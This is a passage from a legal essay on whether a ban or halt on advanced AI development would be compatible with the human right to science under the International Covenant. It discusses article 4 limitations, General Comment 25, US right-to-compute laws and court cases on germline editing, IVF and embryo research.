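Paragraph 83 suggests that states could not avoid their duties under the Covenant by acting together to impose an international ban. The Committee recalls that states taking part in the decisions of international organisations "cannot ignore their human rights obligations", and says they should use their votes to ensure respect for the right to science. If a UN body adopted a ban on advanced AI, each party to the Covenant that voted for it would still need a justification that satisfied article 4. Most governments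 negotiating such a treaty would face this constraint, though the United States would not.

Paragraph 83 also affects what the treaty should contain. The agreements the Committee has in mind deal largely with intellectual property and traditional knowledge, but it wants them to help developing countries build the capacity to produce and share science. That reasoning seems to extend to AI. If a treaty froze development at its present level and left the best existing systems with a few companies in rich countries, poorer countries could fairly complain that they had lost the chance to catch up and received nothing in exchange. The treaty would be easier to defend if it guaranteed them access to existing models and a part in any research it still permitted.

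The Committee has a reason to prefer a treaty to separate national bans, because it argues in paragraph 74 that fragmented national responses to new technologies would create gaps in governance and perpetuate technological divides between countries. Opponents of a national halt, who often argue that it would just move the work abroad, could quote this passage. But the passage supports international regulation, which might include an international halt.

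### Domestic courts

The quickest way to challenge a ban would normally be through the courts of the country that imposed it. The Committee holds in paragraph 89 that the right is enforceable and "therefore also justiciable", meaning that courts can decide cases about it. It wants states to provide effective remedies for violations, whether by action or by failure to act. One of the core obligations is to have a national law on the right to science that includes legal remedies.

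The orders a court could make depend on the country's law. Judges in some countries might suspend a ban, annul it or award compensation, while those in others cannot apply the Covenant at all. Courts in the United Kingdom do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, which it has not done with the Covenant. A British developer would have to argue that ministers had exceeded their powers or acted irrationally, or rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Parliament has made enforceable. None of these claims requires the right to science, and the courts could not strike down a ban passed by Parliament itself.

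### Complaints to the Committee

Under the Optional Protocol, people can complain to the Committee that a state party has violated their Covenant rights. They must be under that state's jurisdiction and must normally have tried its courts first. Two people brought such a complaint in *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy*, a case about fertility treatment and embryo research that *Earlier bans tested against the right* examines.

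Italy joined the Protocol in 2015, so an Italian who lost access to ChatGPT when the country suspended it in 2023 could in theory have complained. In practice, the chatbot was back long before any case could have passed through the Italian courts. A longer ban would leave more time, but a complainant must also be a victim of the alleged violation. A researcher whose project the ban had stopped could show that, and so perhaps could someone who relied on the withdrawn system for medical information. A patient who hoped that a system not yet built would find a cure would have great difficulty showing it.

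If the Committee finds a violation, it sends the state its views and recommendations, which may include compensation or a change in the law. The state has to consider these and reply in writing within six months, but the Committee cannot annul a ban or force the state to follow its recommendations.

The Protocol also allows one state to bring a complaint against another, but only if both have accepted the procedure. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Belgium, El Salvador, Finland, Portugal and San Marino have done so. The same five have agreed to let the Committee investigate serious and systematic violations on their territory. None of the countries with the largest AI industries has accepted either procedure, so a government that wanted to contest another's halt would have to use diplomacy.

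### The Committee's reviews of states

Every party to the Covenant must report periodically to the Committee on how it is carrying out its duties. The Committee questions the government's representatives and then publishes conclusions and recommendations. This is the Committee's only regular means of examining China or the United Kingdom, because neither has accepted individual complaints.

A review can lead a government to state its position publicly, but it cannot result in an order or an award. Universities or AI companies could send the Committee their own account of a ban and ask it to question the government. The Committee might then recommend that the government review the ban or explain why a milder measure would not be enough. They would be raising a neglected topic, since the Committee observed in 2020 that science was one of the areas to which states gave the least attention in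 their reports.

### The "right to compute" in American states

The Covenant does not bind the United States, so the more realistic legal objections there come from American law. One is based on a new "right to compute", which Montana became the first state to enact. The governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The term "computational resources" covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four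 examples:

- having critical infrastructure that an AI system controls adopt a risk management policy;
- dealing with deception and fraud;
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances caused by the physical infrastructure of data centres.

Montana's test is more demanding than the Committee's, at least on paper. Both require the least restrictive means, but article 4 allows limitations that promote the general welfare, while Montana requires an interest of the highest order. Preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify, because the Act's list of examples is open-ended even though it doesn't include catastrophe. The Montana Legislature acknowledged in the Act's preamble that industry leaders fear a high risk to public health and safety from some uses of powerful computing. The state would have more trouble proving that a ban on large training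 runs was "demonstrably necessary" while experts still disagreed about the danger.

The Act is less useful to an opponent of a halt than its name suggests. It binds only the state and its local governments and expressly does not alter federal law, so it would not affect a ban by Congress. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature could repeal. And it protects computing only for "lawful purposes". If the legislature made it a crime to train a model above a certain size, the state could use that wording to argue that such training was no longer lawful and that the Act did not apply. A court might well reject this argument, since it would leave the Act with almost no effect.

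The bill originally had a provision on shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure under AI control, which an earlier version of its title referred to. The enacted version instead requires whoever deploys such a system to develop a risk management policy after deployment.

Other states have followed more slowly. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*, also signed in 2025, stops cities and counties from regulating the lawful use of computing power in a home, so it would not protect a frontier data centre. In New Hampshire, the House rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject. A 2026 bill there with a test like Montana's did not become law either; Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent to interim study. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* was still in a House committee in March 2026, and legislators in South Carolina have introduced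 a similar bill.

More may come, because the idea has organised support. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has a model bill called the *Right to Compute Act*, with a preamble much like Montana's. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reports that the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that tracks what it considers abusive limits on local government, found 12 bills in nine states that would restrict local regulation of AI. Some of them are right-to-compute bills.

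In *right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue for right-to-compute laws on behalf of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for them. They say governments should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They oppose, for example, licensing rules tied to computing thresholds, under which a university or start-up could not train an advanced model without official approval. They also criticise California's SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models according to their scale, though they accept that its thresholds were meant to catch only the largest developers. A ban on training runs above a threshold is therefore close to the kind of rule they most want to prevent.

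Like the objection from the right to science, their argument puts the burden of justification on the government, but it starts from liberty and property. Montana's Act is based on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression, and it protects people who own or use computers. It gives no claim to a patient who would have benefited from someone else's research, whereas Article 15 covers that patient too.

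### Free speech

An American developer facing a federal ban would probably rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which courts have already applied to software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export controls on encryption programs, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that code can be speech but found that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed, so the government did not need as strong a justification.

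*Junger* would help most against an international ban that also forbids researchers to publish. If Congress only banned training runs above some amount of computing power, *Corley* seems the closer precedent, because such a ban targets what the computers do. The developer could reply that training a model is a step towards producing speech, much as buying paper is a step towards printing a newspaper. Courts have sometimes accepted similar arguments when a government singled out the press, but a limit on computing power would apply regardless of what the model would output.

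## When a state may restrict science

An American court hearing a free speech challenge to a ban on training runs would first ask whether the ban targeted expression. Under the Covenant, a government may have to justify restrictions on many parts of science besides expression, and all of these restrictions must meet the conditions in article 4. Premise 4 of the objection depends on what counts as a restriction, and premise 5 depends on what article 4 requires of one.

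### What counts as a limitation

A limitation is a restriction that a state places on a right and must justify. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights mentions several kinds in General Comment 25. A state might interfere with research directly, for example by dictating researchers' aims or methods. It might stop them from publishing, although under paragraph 50 scientists have "in principle" a right to publish their results. It might obstruct their work with colleagues abroad, which paragraph 42 addresses. Or it might limit people's access to scientific facilities, goods and information.

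Paragraph 50 also covers private contracts. If an AI company forbids its staff to publish, the state should ensure that the restriction is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. The main pressure on collaboration now comes from "research security", the effort to keep sensitive work from foreign rivals. *A Duty to Protect from Science?* examines this effort alongside the right to science. A government that barred foreign researchers from its AI laboratories would limit that right and would need to justify the limit under article 4, even though such rules have become common.

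Some rules about science may not be limitations on the right. In paragraph 18 the Committee treats regulation and certification as part of the right, because the right is to science of good quality. Requiring a medical device to be tested before it is sold could then be a way of fulfilling the right. Yet paragraph 22 lists product safety among the reasons for *limiting* applications, and the Committee doesn't reconcile the two passages. The difference mostly affects the burden of proof, since a state has to defend a limitation, while an objector would have to show that a certification rule goes too far. An outright ban is hard to describe as certification, so a state that imposes one should expect to defend it.

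### The article 4 test

Article 4 permits limitations only by law, only so far as they are compatible with the nature of the right, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". In paragraph 21 the Committee derives further conditions from these words. To illustrate these conditions, suppose a government learns that a new pesticide is poisoning farm workers. It could require protective clothing, ban the pesticide's sale, or ban all research on that family of chemicals.

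**Determined by law.** *The Right to Science in Practice* (Porsdam Mann, Donders and Porsdam) takes the details of this condition from the Limburg Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in 1986. The state must rely on a national law of general application that is already in force. The law must be clear and accessible, must not be arbitrary or discriminatory, and must provide remedies against abuse. Under this condition, a state could restrict the pesticide by statute but not through a minister's private warning to the manufacturer.

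Article 4 allows states to limit the right only **for the general welfare**, which the Covenant does not define. The Covenant's sister treaty on civil and political rights lets states restrict free expression to protect national security, public order, health or morals, but the drafters of article 4 deliberately left out any such list. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe two ways to read the omission. The stricter reading, which they take from the human rights scholar Amrei Müller, is that the word "solely" in article 4 excludes security, order and morality, and leaves only people's social and economic wellbeing. The other is that security, order and morality serve the general welfare and so fall within it. Preventing poisoning qualifies under both readings, as would preventing mass death. The choice of reading matters more for measures such as the Dutch export controls, which would probably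 be defended on security grounds.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues infer from the word "general" in "general welfare" that a state will struggle to justify a limitation that benefits only a select group. Farm workers are a small group too, but a state owes everybody protection from poison. A pesticide ban would fail this test if its real purpose were to spare an older product from competition.

During the drafting, supporters of the phrase "in a democratic society" feared that without it the clause "might very well serve the ends of dictatorship". Porsdam Mann and colleagues take the phrase to require a government that values the interests of each member of society equally, whatever its exact constitution. On that reading, an authoritarian state could hardly ever limit a right lawfully, even to stop a poisoning. It may be better to ask whether the particular measure gives everyone's interests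 equal weight.

**A limitation must be compatible with the nature of the right.** The Committee concludes from this that a limitation must respect the core obligations, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that it must respect dignity and equality. Several of the core obligations are partly circular. One is to remove limitations on research "that are incompatible with article 4". Another is to eliminate laws that "unjustifiably" limit access to science, and a third allows restrictions on the movement of people, goods and knowledge if article 4 justifies them. A state breaches these obligations only if its measure has already failed the article 4 test on other grounds, so they add nothing to that test.

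Another core obligation requires states to ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health and other Covenant rights. If the pesticide were the only thing protecting a region's staple crop, banning it without a substitute might be impermissible, however many workers the ban protected. States must also adopt mechanisms to align their policies with the best available, generally accepted scientific evidence. This makes a restriction harder to defend when the government's reasons are sound but disputed, though the obligation is to have the mechanisms, not to wait for unanimity.

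Where several measures are "reasonably capable" of achieving the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts economic, social and cultural rights least. It may use a harsher measure if the gentler ones would not work. If protective clothing would prevent the poisonings, the government should require it. If workers can't afford the clothing or can't bear it in the heat, the government may ban sales. It could not also ban research, because the ban on sales would already have removed the danger. Since the comparison covers all the Covenant's social and economic rights, a measure that restricts science more may still be the less restrictive one overall if it does less damage to people's work, food or health.

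Even if a restriction is the mildest effective measure, its burdens on the enjoyment of the right must not outweigh its benefits. If the poisonings were rare and slight and the ban would ruin harvests, the government would have to tolerate some harm or find another solution. Read literally, this test favours the state when burdens and benefits are equal. Paragraph 21 gives no method for comparing uncertain scientific benefits with uncertain harms.

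The Committee added this condition late. Uprimny and Mancisidor's *Science and economic, social and cultural rights*, the draft of General Comment 25 released for outside comment in January 2020, explained proportionality only as a duty to choose the least restrictive measure. Under that draft, a state that had found the mildest effective way to prevent a harm would not have had to ask whether preventing it justified the losses the restriction would cause. The version the Committee adopted in March protects science more because it requires states to ask this.

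### Stricter rules for research than for products

In paragraph 22 the Committee allows states to limit applications of science to guarantee the safety and quality of products, and to limit the research process, particularly to protect the dignity, integrity and consent of research participants. But any limitation on the *content* of research "implies a strict burden of justification by States".

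The Committee does not define "content" or "strict". Content presumably means what scientists are trying to find out, rather than how they do so. A strict burden presumably means that a state must have better evidence of harm than it would need to regulate a product, and must explain more fully why a milder measure would not work. Similarly, the Committee applies the precautionary principle more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself.

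The pesticide case shows the reason for the difference. A ban on sales stops the harm and leaves chemists free to learn why the substance is toxic and perhaps to make a safe one. Banning the research would prevent discoveries that nobody can predict, including discoveries about the danger. It would also give officials power over what people may know, which the delegates feared most in the debates of 1948 and 1957.

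The strict burden was another late addition, and the Committee strengthened the freedom of research elsewhere at the same time. Uprimny and Mancisidor had described a freedom to "contribute to" defining the aims and methods of research, which "should be humanely, scientifically, socially and ecologically responsible". The final text lets researchers define their aims and methods, and that sentence no longer requires responsibility. A government can therefore no longer argue that irresponsible research falls outside the freedom, and has to admit that it is limiting the freedom and give its reasons.

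A state is not free to ban something just because it is an application of science. Boggio and Romano, in *Freedom of research and the right to science*, write that a state violates the right when it prohibits drug or biotechnology companies from developing products that apply scientific knowledge. Taken literally, this would make it a violation to ban a drug company from developing a nerve agent. They wrote before General Comment 25 and accept elsewhere that states may limit the right for a legitimate aim, so their claim is better read as applying to prohibitions that lack a good reason. It is still useful for correcting the idea that only laboratories can object to a restriction.

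### Training a large model

The distinction is hard to apply to training a large AI model, because training is both an experiment and a step in manufacturing. When a developer trains a model with more data and computing power than before, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, and finding out is research in the ordinary sense. The training also gives the developer a product it can sell after some further work.

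The state's purpose is a better guide than the developer's, since most developers want both the knowledge and the revenue. If officials forbade scientists to study some technique or publish some result because they objected to what might be learned, they would clearly be limiting the content of research. A cap on computing power looks more like a limit on the research process, because it applies whatever question the researchers are asking and targets a powerful object rather than a piece of knowledge.

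A developer could fairly answer that researchers must train a very large model to directly investigate some questions about how such models behave. For those questions, a limit on the means of research also limits its content, much as a ban on telescopes would limit astronomy. The developer could add that a cap makes no exception for a university that intends to study the model and never release it.

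A cap on training probably limits the research process and, for one class of questions, the content too. A state would be unwise to rely on the easier standard for restricting products. But the strict burden should weigh less on a cap that leaves most questions open than on a law that forbids studying a subject.

Article 2(6) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) is broader. It exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, including work by commercial developers, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. EU legislators therefore mostly treated training as research until the developer releases the result. The Act's preamble refers to respect for the freedom of science,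 and Boggio and Romano note that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint".

Even this line is not exact, because a duty under the Act can arise while a model is still being trained. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of a model meant for the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

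The exemptions show that a legislature can regulate AI heavily and still leave research mostly alone, but not that human rights law requires it to, because legislators may exempt research for other reasons, such as helping local industry. An exemption that ends at release works only if the danger comes from release. Supporters of a halt also fear what could happen during training or in-house testing, when the exemption still applies.

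### Losing a benefit and never getting it

A restriction may also conflict with the Committee's presumption against retrogressive measures, which reduce the existing enjoyment of a right. Even in exceptional circumstances, paragraph 24 requires the state to show that such a measure is necessary and proportionate, ensure that it does not disproportionately harm disadvantaged groups, and meet its core obligations.

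Porsdam Mann and colleagues distinguish retrogressive measures from limitations. A limitation resolves a conflict between a right and something else of value, such as other people's safety. States usually resort to a retrogressive measure because they lack resources, for instance in a recession or after a natural disaster. The Committee's criteria for judging retrogressive measures reflect this. They include the country's level of development, its economic situation, other serious claims on its resources, and whether it looked for low-cost options or refused foreign help. A rich state that bans a technology because it is dangerous can hardly claim to be short of money, so most of these criteria are irrelevant to it.

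The categories can overlap. A government that withdraws a medicine over its side effects limits the right for safety reasons and also takes away something patients already have. Müller has proposed a single standard for both kinds of measure, partly because a state might otherwise claim a lack of resources to avoid article 4. This seems sensible, because it would be strange if a well-founded safety measure met the requirements of article 4 but failed because the country was not in a recession.

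There is a good argument that a state takes nothing away when it bans a technology that does not exist yet. Porsdam Mann and colleagues measure retrogression against the *previous* level of enjoyment, and nobody has enjoyed a future system. People who would have used it are no worse off than before the ban. On this reading, the state may still have limited the freedom of research, but the presumption in paragraph 24 does not apply.

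The opposing argument starts from the Committee's examples, such as the removal of science programmes and new barriers to people's participation in scientific activities. In both cases, people lose a working system of research, including the freedom to take part in it, rather than a finished product. They already enjoy that system even though its future results are unknown, so a ban on previously lawful research immediately reduces that freedom.

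Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. Researchers whose work becomes illegal have lost an existing freedom and can reasonably invoke paragraph 24. Members of the public who hoped to use the results have lost only a possible future benefit. They would have a stronger case if the ban held back science as a whole, from which people already benefit.

The researchers' argument has a slightly perverse consequence, which is that a state takes away less by prohibiting a line of work before anyone has started it than by waiting until thousands of people have built careers on it. Yet by then there may be much better evidence of danger. This is a reason not to give the classification too much weight.

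A government might also hope to suspend the right altogether by declaring an emergency. Lawyers call this a derogation. The treaty on civil and political rights has a clause permitting derogations, but the Covenant does not. Porsdam Mann and colleagues find the Committee's position on derogations unclear, except that it insists core obligations continue to apply. A state that considered AI an emergency would be safer relying on article 4.

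### Research on controlled drugs

In paragraph 68, the Committee gives drug control as its own example of a prohibition that impedes science. Three UN conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, oblige states to control substances such as cannabis. The Committee writes that these conventions impair research by classifying some substances as harmful and without scientific or medical value, and that some of the classifications lacked sufficient scientific support. It cites credible evidence that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. A state that prohibits research on such substances must satisfy article 4 and also weigh the ban against its duties under the right to health.

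The Committee does not apply the test to the prohibition, but how it would apply is fairly clear. The rules are in treaties and statutes, so they have a basis in law. Protecting people from addiction and poisoning serves the general welfare. However, the prohibition may conflict with the core obligations, because a state that prevents the development of an epilepsy drug may be blocking an application critical to health. A total ban on research is also not the least restrictive means if licences, secure storage and inspections would prevent the drugs from being diverted to illegal use. The conventions themselves allow medical and scientific use. Finally, the harm from the small amount of cannabis that might leak from a licensed laboratory seems minor compared with the loss of a treatment.

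A state cannot answer all this by pointing to the drug conventions. The Committee tells governments to harmonise their duties under both sets of treaties by regularly revising their policies on controlled substances, though it does not ask them to abandon drug control. The guideline *Right to benefit from scientific progress and its applications* is part of a set of international guidelines on human rights and drug policy. It calls for research on controlled drugs to be free from censorship and political interference, but it asks states only to "consider" reviewing the lists of controlled substances in light of recent evidence.

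The emphasis on revision matters beyond drugs, because a justification that was adequate when a state imposed a ban can become inadequate as evidence accumulates. But research on the banned substance may be the only source of that evidence, and by making such research difficult, a ban can prevent people from finding the evidence against it. A state that wants to satisfy article 4 over many years therefore has good reason to keep some way of discovering that it was wrong, such as licensed studies.

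The Committee's example of drug research is an imperfect guide to more dangerous science, because it leaves open what a state may do when the experiment itself could cause the harm. Cannabis harms people who consume it, but a scientist who studies it in a locked laboratory endangers almost nobody. For some work on viruses, licences and locked doors may not be enough, and a wider restriction could be the least restrictive measure that works.

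### Criticism of the test

The most common complaint about these rules is that they are too vague. Boggio and Romano found the content of the right unsettled and wanted scientists and patients to bring cases, including challenges to bans on embryo research, so that rulings would gradually define it. General Comment 25 has since listed duties, but few decisions have applied the test. The same problem arose in the Committee's work on drugs. The Committee decided in October 2022 to prepare a general comment on drug policies, according to *UN CESCR general comment on drug policies* (2022), a briefing from IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations. Norway's national human rights institution, NIM, responded to the outline by asking for stringent legal method and a closer look at what proportionality involves. Yu, writing about intellectual property, also sees a need for different ways of balancing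 conflicting rights.

Vagueness of this kind is common in human rights law. Courts have applied equally vague terms to free speech for decades, and the meaning of those terms has become clearer as cases accumulated. But this does little to help a government or laboratory that needs an answer before any cases have been decided.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a four-stage test for deciding when a state may restrict science. An official first asks whether the matter falls under the right, then whether the policy is a derogation, a retrogressive measure or a limitation, and then whether it meets the conditions of article 4. If several policies survive, the official must choose the one most likely to produce the greatest general welfare. They acknowledge that this last requirement is their own, and it looks too demanding. Article 4 requires a limitation to promote the general welfare, not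 to maximise it. If the fourth stage were law, a state could violate the right by adopting the second-best of several acceptable policies, even though the Committee allows states wide discretion.

Others could object that the Committee has made article 4 stricter than the states agreed to, since proportionality is only an inference and the article contains no special burden for research. Porsdam Mann and colleagues infer proportionality from practice under the treaty on civil and political rights, and claim only that it is "plausible" to apply it here. The best defence of the Committee is that without proportionality, a state could close an entire field of science for a trivial gain in welfare, provided that it passed a law, which would make the right nearly worthless. The strict burden for research also has some support in the text, because in article 15(3) states undertake to respect a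 freedom they call "indispensable".

The test may also look too lenient. In 2012 the Special Rapporteur, Farida Shaheed, wrote that limitations had to be "strictly necessary" for the general welfare. Boggio and Romano quote this phrase, but paragraph 21 does not contain it. The legal scholar Klaus Beiter wants to add a criterion, "adequacy for science", under which decisions about science should above all serve science and researchers should take a leading part in them. But the requirement that a limitation be compatible with the nature of the right already protects what science needs to function. Beiter's criterion would also be poorly suited to research that endangers people outside the laboratory. Article 4 makes the general welfare the purpose of a limitation, and although researchers know most about their own work, they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else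 should accept.

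## Earlier bans tested against the right

In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists asked for limits on editing the genes of human embryos, a field in which several of them worked. A legal scholar replied that those limits would be hard to reconcile with the Covenant. This dispute is the closest parallel to one over halting AI. No court has ruled on it, but courts and the Committee have ruled on bans on fertility treatment and embryo research, in cases where people invoked the right to benefit from scientific progress alongside more familiar rights.

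### The proposed germline moratorium

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting and altering DNA. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV. *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law?* (Van Beers, 2020) recounts that the procedure worked only partially, if at all, and also caused unintended genetic changes.

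Four months later, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis et al., 2019) called for a global moratorium on clinical use. Its 18 signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had both helped develop CRISPR. Each country would voluntarily pledge, without a treaty, to permit no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, it could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, openly assessed whether the use was justified, and found broad support among its own people.

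The signatories gave three main reasons for their plan. The technique was not yet safe or effective enough to use on a future child. Few couples needed it, because most people at risk of passing on a genetic disease could already have a healthy child by testing embryos before implantation. Scientists and doctors should not decide alone whether to make heritable changes, because those changes could affect the whole species. The signatories accepted that their plan would slow the field down.

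The moratorium was narrow. It would cover the implantation of edited embryos and the creation of children from edited eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research or the editing of non-reproductive cells, as Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. Yeager reported in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* that the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Royal Society were among those supporting the call.

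### Boggio's objection

Boggio (2019) replied in a letter to *Nature*, *Would a Gene-editing Ban Fit Human Rights Law?* He argues that because article 15 obliges states to respect the freedom indispensable for research, biomedical research is permitted by default, "arguably including clinical studies involving edited germline cells". Any restriction must meet the conditions of article 4. In his view, long-established rules, such as those on ethical approval and informed consent, meet these conditions because they clearly protect the welfare of specific individuals. He considers the moratorium "of doubtful utility in promoting general welfare", because clinical research might prevent inherited disease. He prefers a policy based on transparency and accountability.

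The first half of this argument is sound and would apply to AI with few changes. But it only shows that a moratorium needs a justification, and Boggio deals with the justification in a single sentence. He counts the diseases that clinical research might prevent but leaves out the risk to children born from edited embryos. He also doesn't answer the point that embryo testing already meets most of the need. And it isn't clear that the moratorium fails his own test, since those children would be specific individuals too and could not have consented to the experiment.

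Boggio has developed the positive side of his view with others. Boggio, Knoppers and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Right to Science and the Regulation of Human Germline Engineering*, object that existing national laws obstruct scientific and clinical advances, and call for "shared governance rather than tech-locked prohibitions". Romano, Boggio and Almqvist (2019), in *The Governance of Human (Germline) Genome Modification*, draw five principles from human rights law: freedom of research, the sharing of benefits, solidarity, respect for human dignity, and respect for the rights of others. Boggio and Romano (2025), in *Rights-Based Reforms of the Governance of Human Heritable Gene Editing*, acknowledge that the legal question is unsettled and that the international consensus opposes clinical use. They use the right to science to identify what states must do, in national law and through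 scientific cooperation, to bring governance of the field into line with human rights.

These proposals mostly address how to govern germline editing and do less to show that a pause is unlawful. Only the first of the five principles clearly counts against a pause. A state could share benefits, respect dignity and cooperate with foreign scientists while forbidding clinical use for five years. A moratorium with an end date also seems to avoid much of the complaint about "tech-locked" laws, if that term means bans that stay the same while the technology improves.

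### The case for the existing bans

Many countries prohibited germline editing for reproduction before anyone could do it. Van Beers traces these laws to the late 1990s and to two international texts of 1997, UNESCO's declaration on the human genome and the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (the Oviedo Convention). Article 13 of the convention permits an intervention on the human genome only if it does not aim to change the genome of any descendants.

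Van Beers criticises the growing number of proposals to lift bans on germline editing for therapeutic uses once the technique is safe. She doubts that anyone can realistically separate therapy from enhancement. She also thinks the proposals rely on a "one-dimensional" understanding of human rights, whereas the existing bans rest on dignity, justice and equality. Finally, she argues that if safety is the only question left, scientists will in effect regulate themselves, and the public will have little chance to discuss whether germline editing fits the kind of society it wants.

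If she is right, human rights law contains reasons for a ban as well as against one, and Boggio's default accounts for only some of them. Her appeal to dignity will not persuade everyone, since people disagree about whether editing out a disease offends anyone's dignity. Supporters of an AI halt do not need that argument, because they mainly fear that people will die or lose control of their future. Her point about self-regulation applies directly to AI.

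A European government that bans germline editing can cite a human rights treaty that contains the ban. Supporters of halting AI cannot do the same, because no human rights treaty forbids the development of advanced AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each party only to assess whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or ban. This duty does not extend to halting development.

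Poli (2021), in *Human germline genome editing and human rights law*, takes a position between Boggio's and van Beers's. She would keep the prohibition on clinical research and use, but argues that a total ban on basic and pre-clinical research could violate article 15, as could practical obstacles such as forbidding scientists to use embryos left over from fertility treatment. She adds that this research gives the public the knowledge it needs to debate clinical use. Poli can separate research from use quite cleanly because the implantation of an embryo is an obvious boundary. AI has no boundary that both sides accept, since supporters of a halt fear some systems even before release.

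### In vitro fertilisation in Costa Rica

The most successful appeal to scientific progress against a ban came in *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In 1995 Costa Rica issued a decree allowing in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer embryos to the womb. The constitutional chamber of the country's Supreme Court annulled the decree in March 2000 because it held that the law protected human life absolutely from conception and that doctors performing IVF knowingly exposed embryos to a high risk of death. Nine couples challenged the resulting ban. It had interrupted treatment for some of them, and others had travelled abroad for IVF.

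The Court held that Costa Rica had violated the couples' rights to personal integrity, personal liberty, and private and family life, and their right to found a family, all under the American Convention on Human Rights. One of the six judges dissented. The violations did not include the right to science, but the Court mentioned that right in its reasoning. Citing article 15 of the Covenant and two inter-American texts, it held that the rights to private life and to found a family extend to benefiting from scientific progress. People therefore had a right to the best available services in assisted reproduction, free from disproportionate restrictions. The couples' claim depended on the older rights, and the Court used scientific progress to explain why a right to decide whether to have children included access to a particular technology.

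Costa Rica argued that it had not really banned IVF, because its constitutional chamber had left open the possibility of a better technique and the country would allow IVF once it put no embryos at risk. The Court found that this condition was in practice a ban because nobody could meet it. Twelve years after the chamber's ruling, nobody was practising IVF in the country, and the evidence was that no form of it could avoid all risk of losing embryos.

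The Court then weighed the harm the ban caused against the protection it gave embryos. The harm was severe, particularly for people with no other way to have a biological child. One couple had been through 21 artificial inseminations. Ten of the 18 claimants could not afford treatment abroad, so the ban affected them more than it affected richer couples. The Court found that an embryo before implantation was not a person under the Convention, and that the ban protected embryos only slightly, because many are also lost in natural pregnancy. Costa Rica also permitted artificial insemination, after which embryos can be lost too.

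Expert witnesses disagreed about whether more embryos are lost in IVF than in nature. One put the losses at about 30 per cent in nature and 90 per cent in IVF, while another thought the technique itself caused no extra deaths. The Court declined to decide which theory was correct, and relied on the fact that both processes involve losses. A court could not settle a case about AI so easily, because experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, and there is no ordinary rate of catastrophe to compare the risk with.

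The judges also refused to accept uncertainty about whether IVF would work as a defence. The ban violated the couples' rights by taking away their choice of treatment, whether or not IVF would have given any of them a child. This reasoning may help people who lose access to an AI system they already use, since they would not have to prove that its answers would have been correct.

Costa Rica made no progress towards complying for three years, according to *IVF in Costa Rica* (Valerio, 2017), and the victims' lawyers then obtained a new hearing in September 2015. After the hearing, the president authorised IVF by decree. The constitutional chamber struck the decree down, but in February 2016 the Inter-American Court ordered that it remain in force.

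### Donating embryos in Italy

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 forbids experiments on human embryos and allows research only if it is meant to protect the embryo concerned. Offenders face two to six years in prison. Adelina Parrillo, the claimant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), had five frozen embryos from fertility treatment in 2002, before the law existed. After her partner was killed in Iraq in 2003, she decided not to have the embryos implanted and wanted to donate them to research on diseases that are difficult to cure. The clinic refused because of the law.

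The European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to benefit from science, so Parrillo relied on her rights to respect for private life, protection of possessions, and freedom of expression. She argued that research was a fundamental aspect of freedom of expression. In 2013 the Court declared the expression complaint inadmissible, which left no claim centred on freedom of research. It later rejected the property claim too, holding that embryos are not possessions.

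The private life claim got further but also failed. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Human rights court upholds Italy's prohibition on donating embryos to science*, the Court agreed that the fate of the embryos concerned Parrillo's private life, because they contained her DNA and so formed part of her identity. But it gave Italy a wide margin of appreciation, or room to make its own judgement, because embryo research was a sensitive subject and European countries had no consensus on it. The vote was 16 to 1, according to Halsbury's Law Exchange's *Donating embryos for medical research* (2015), with Judge Sajó dissenting (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sajó*, 2015).

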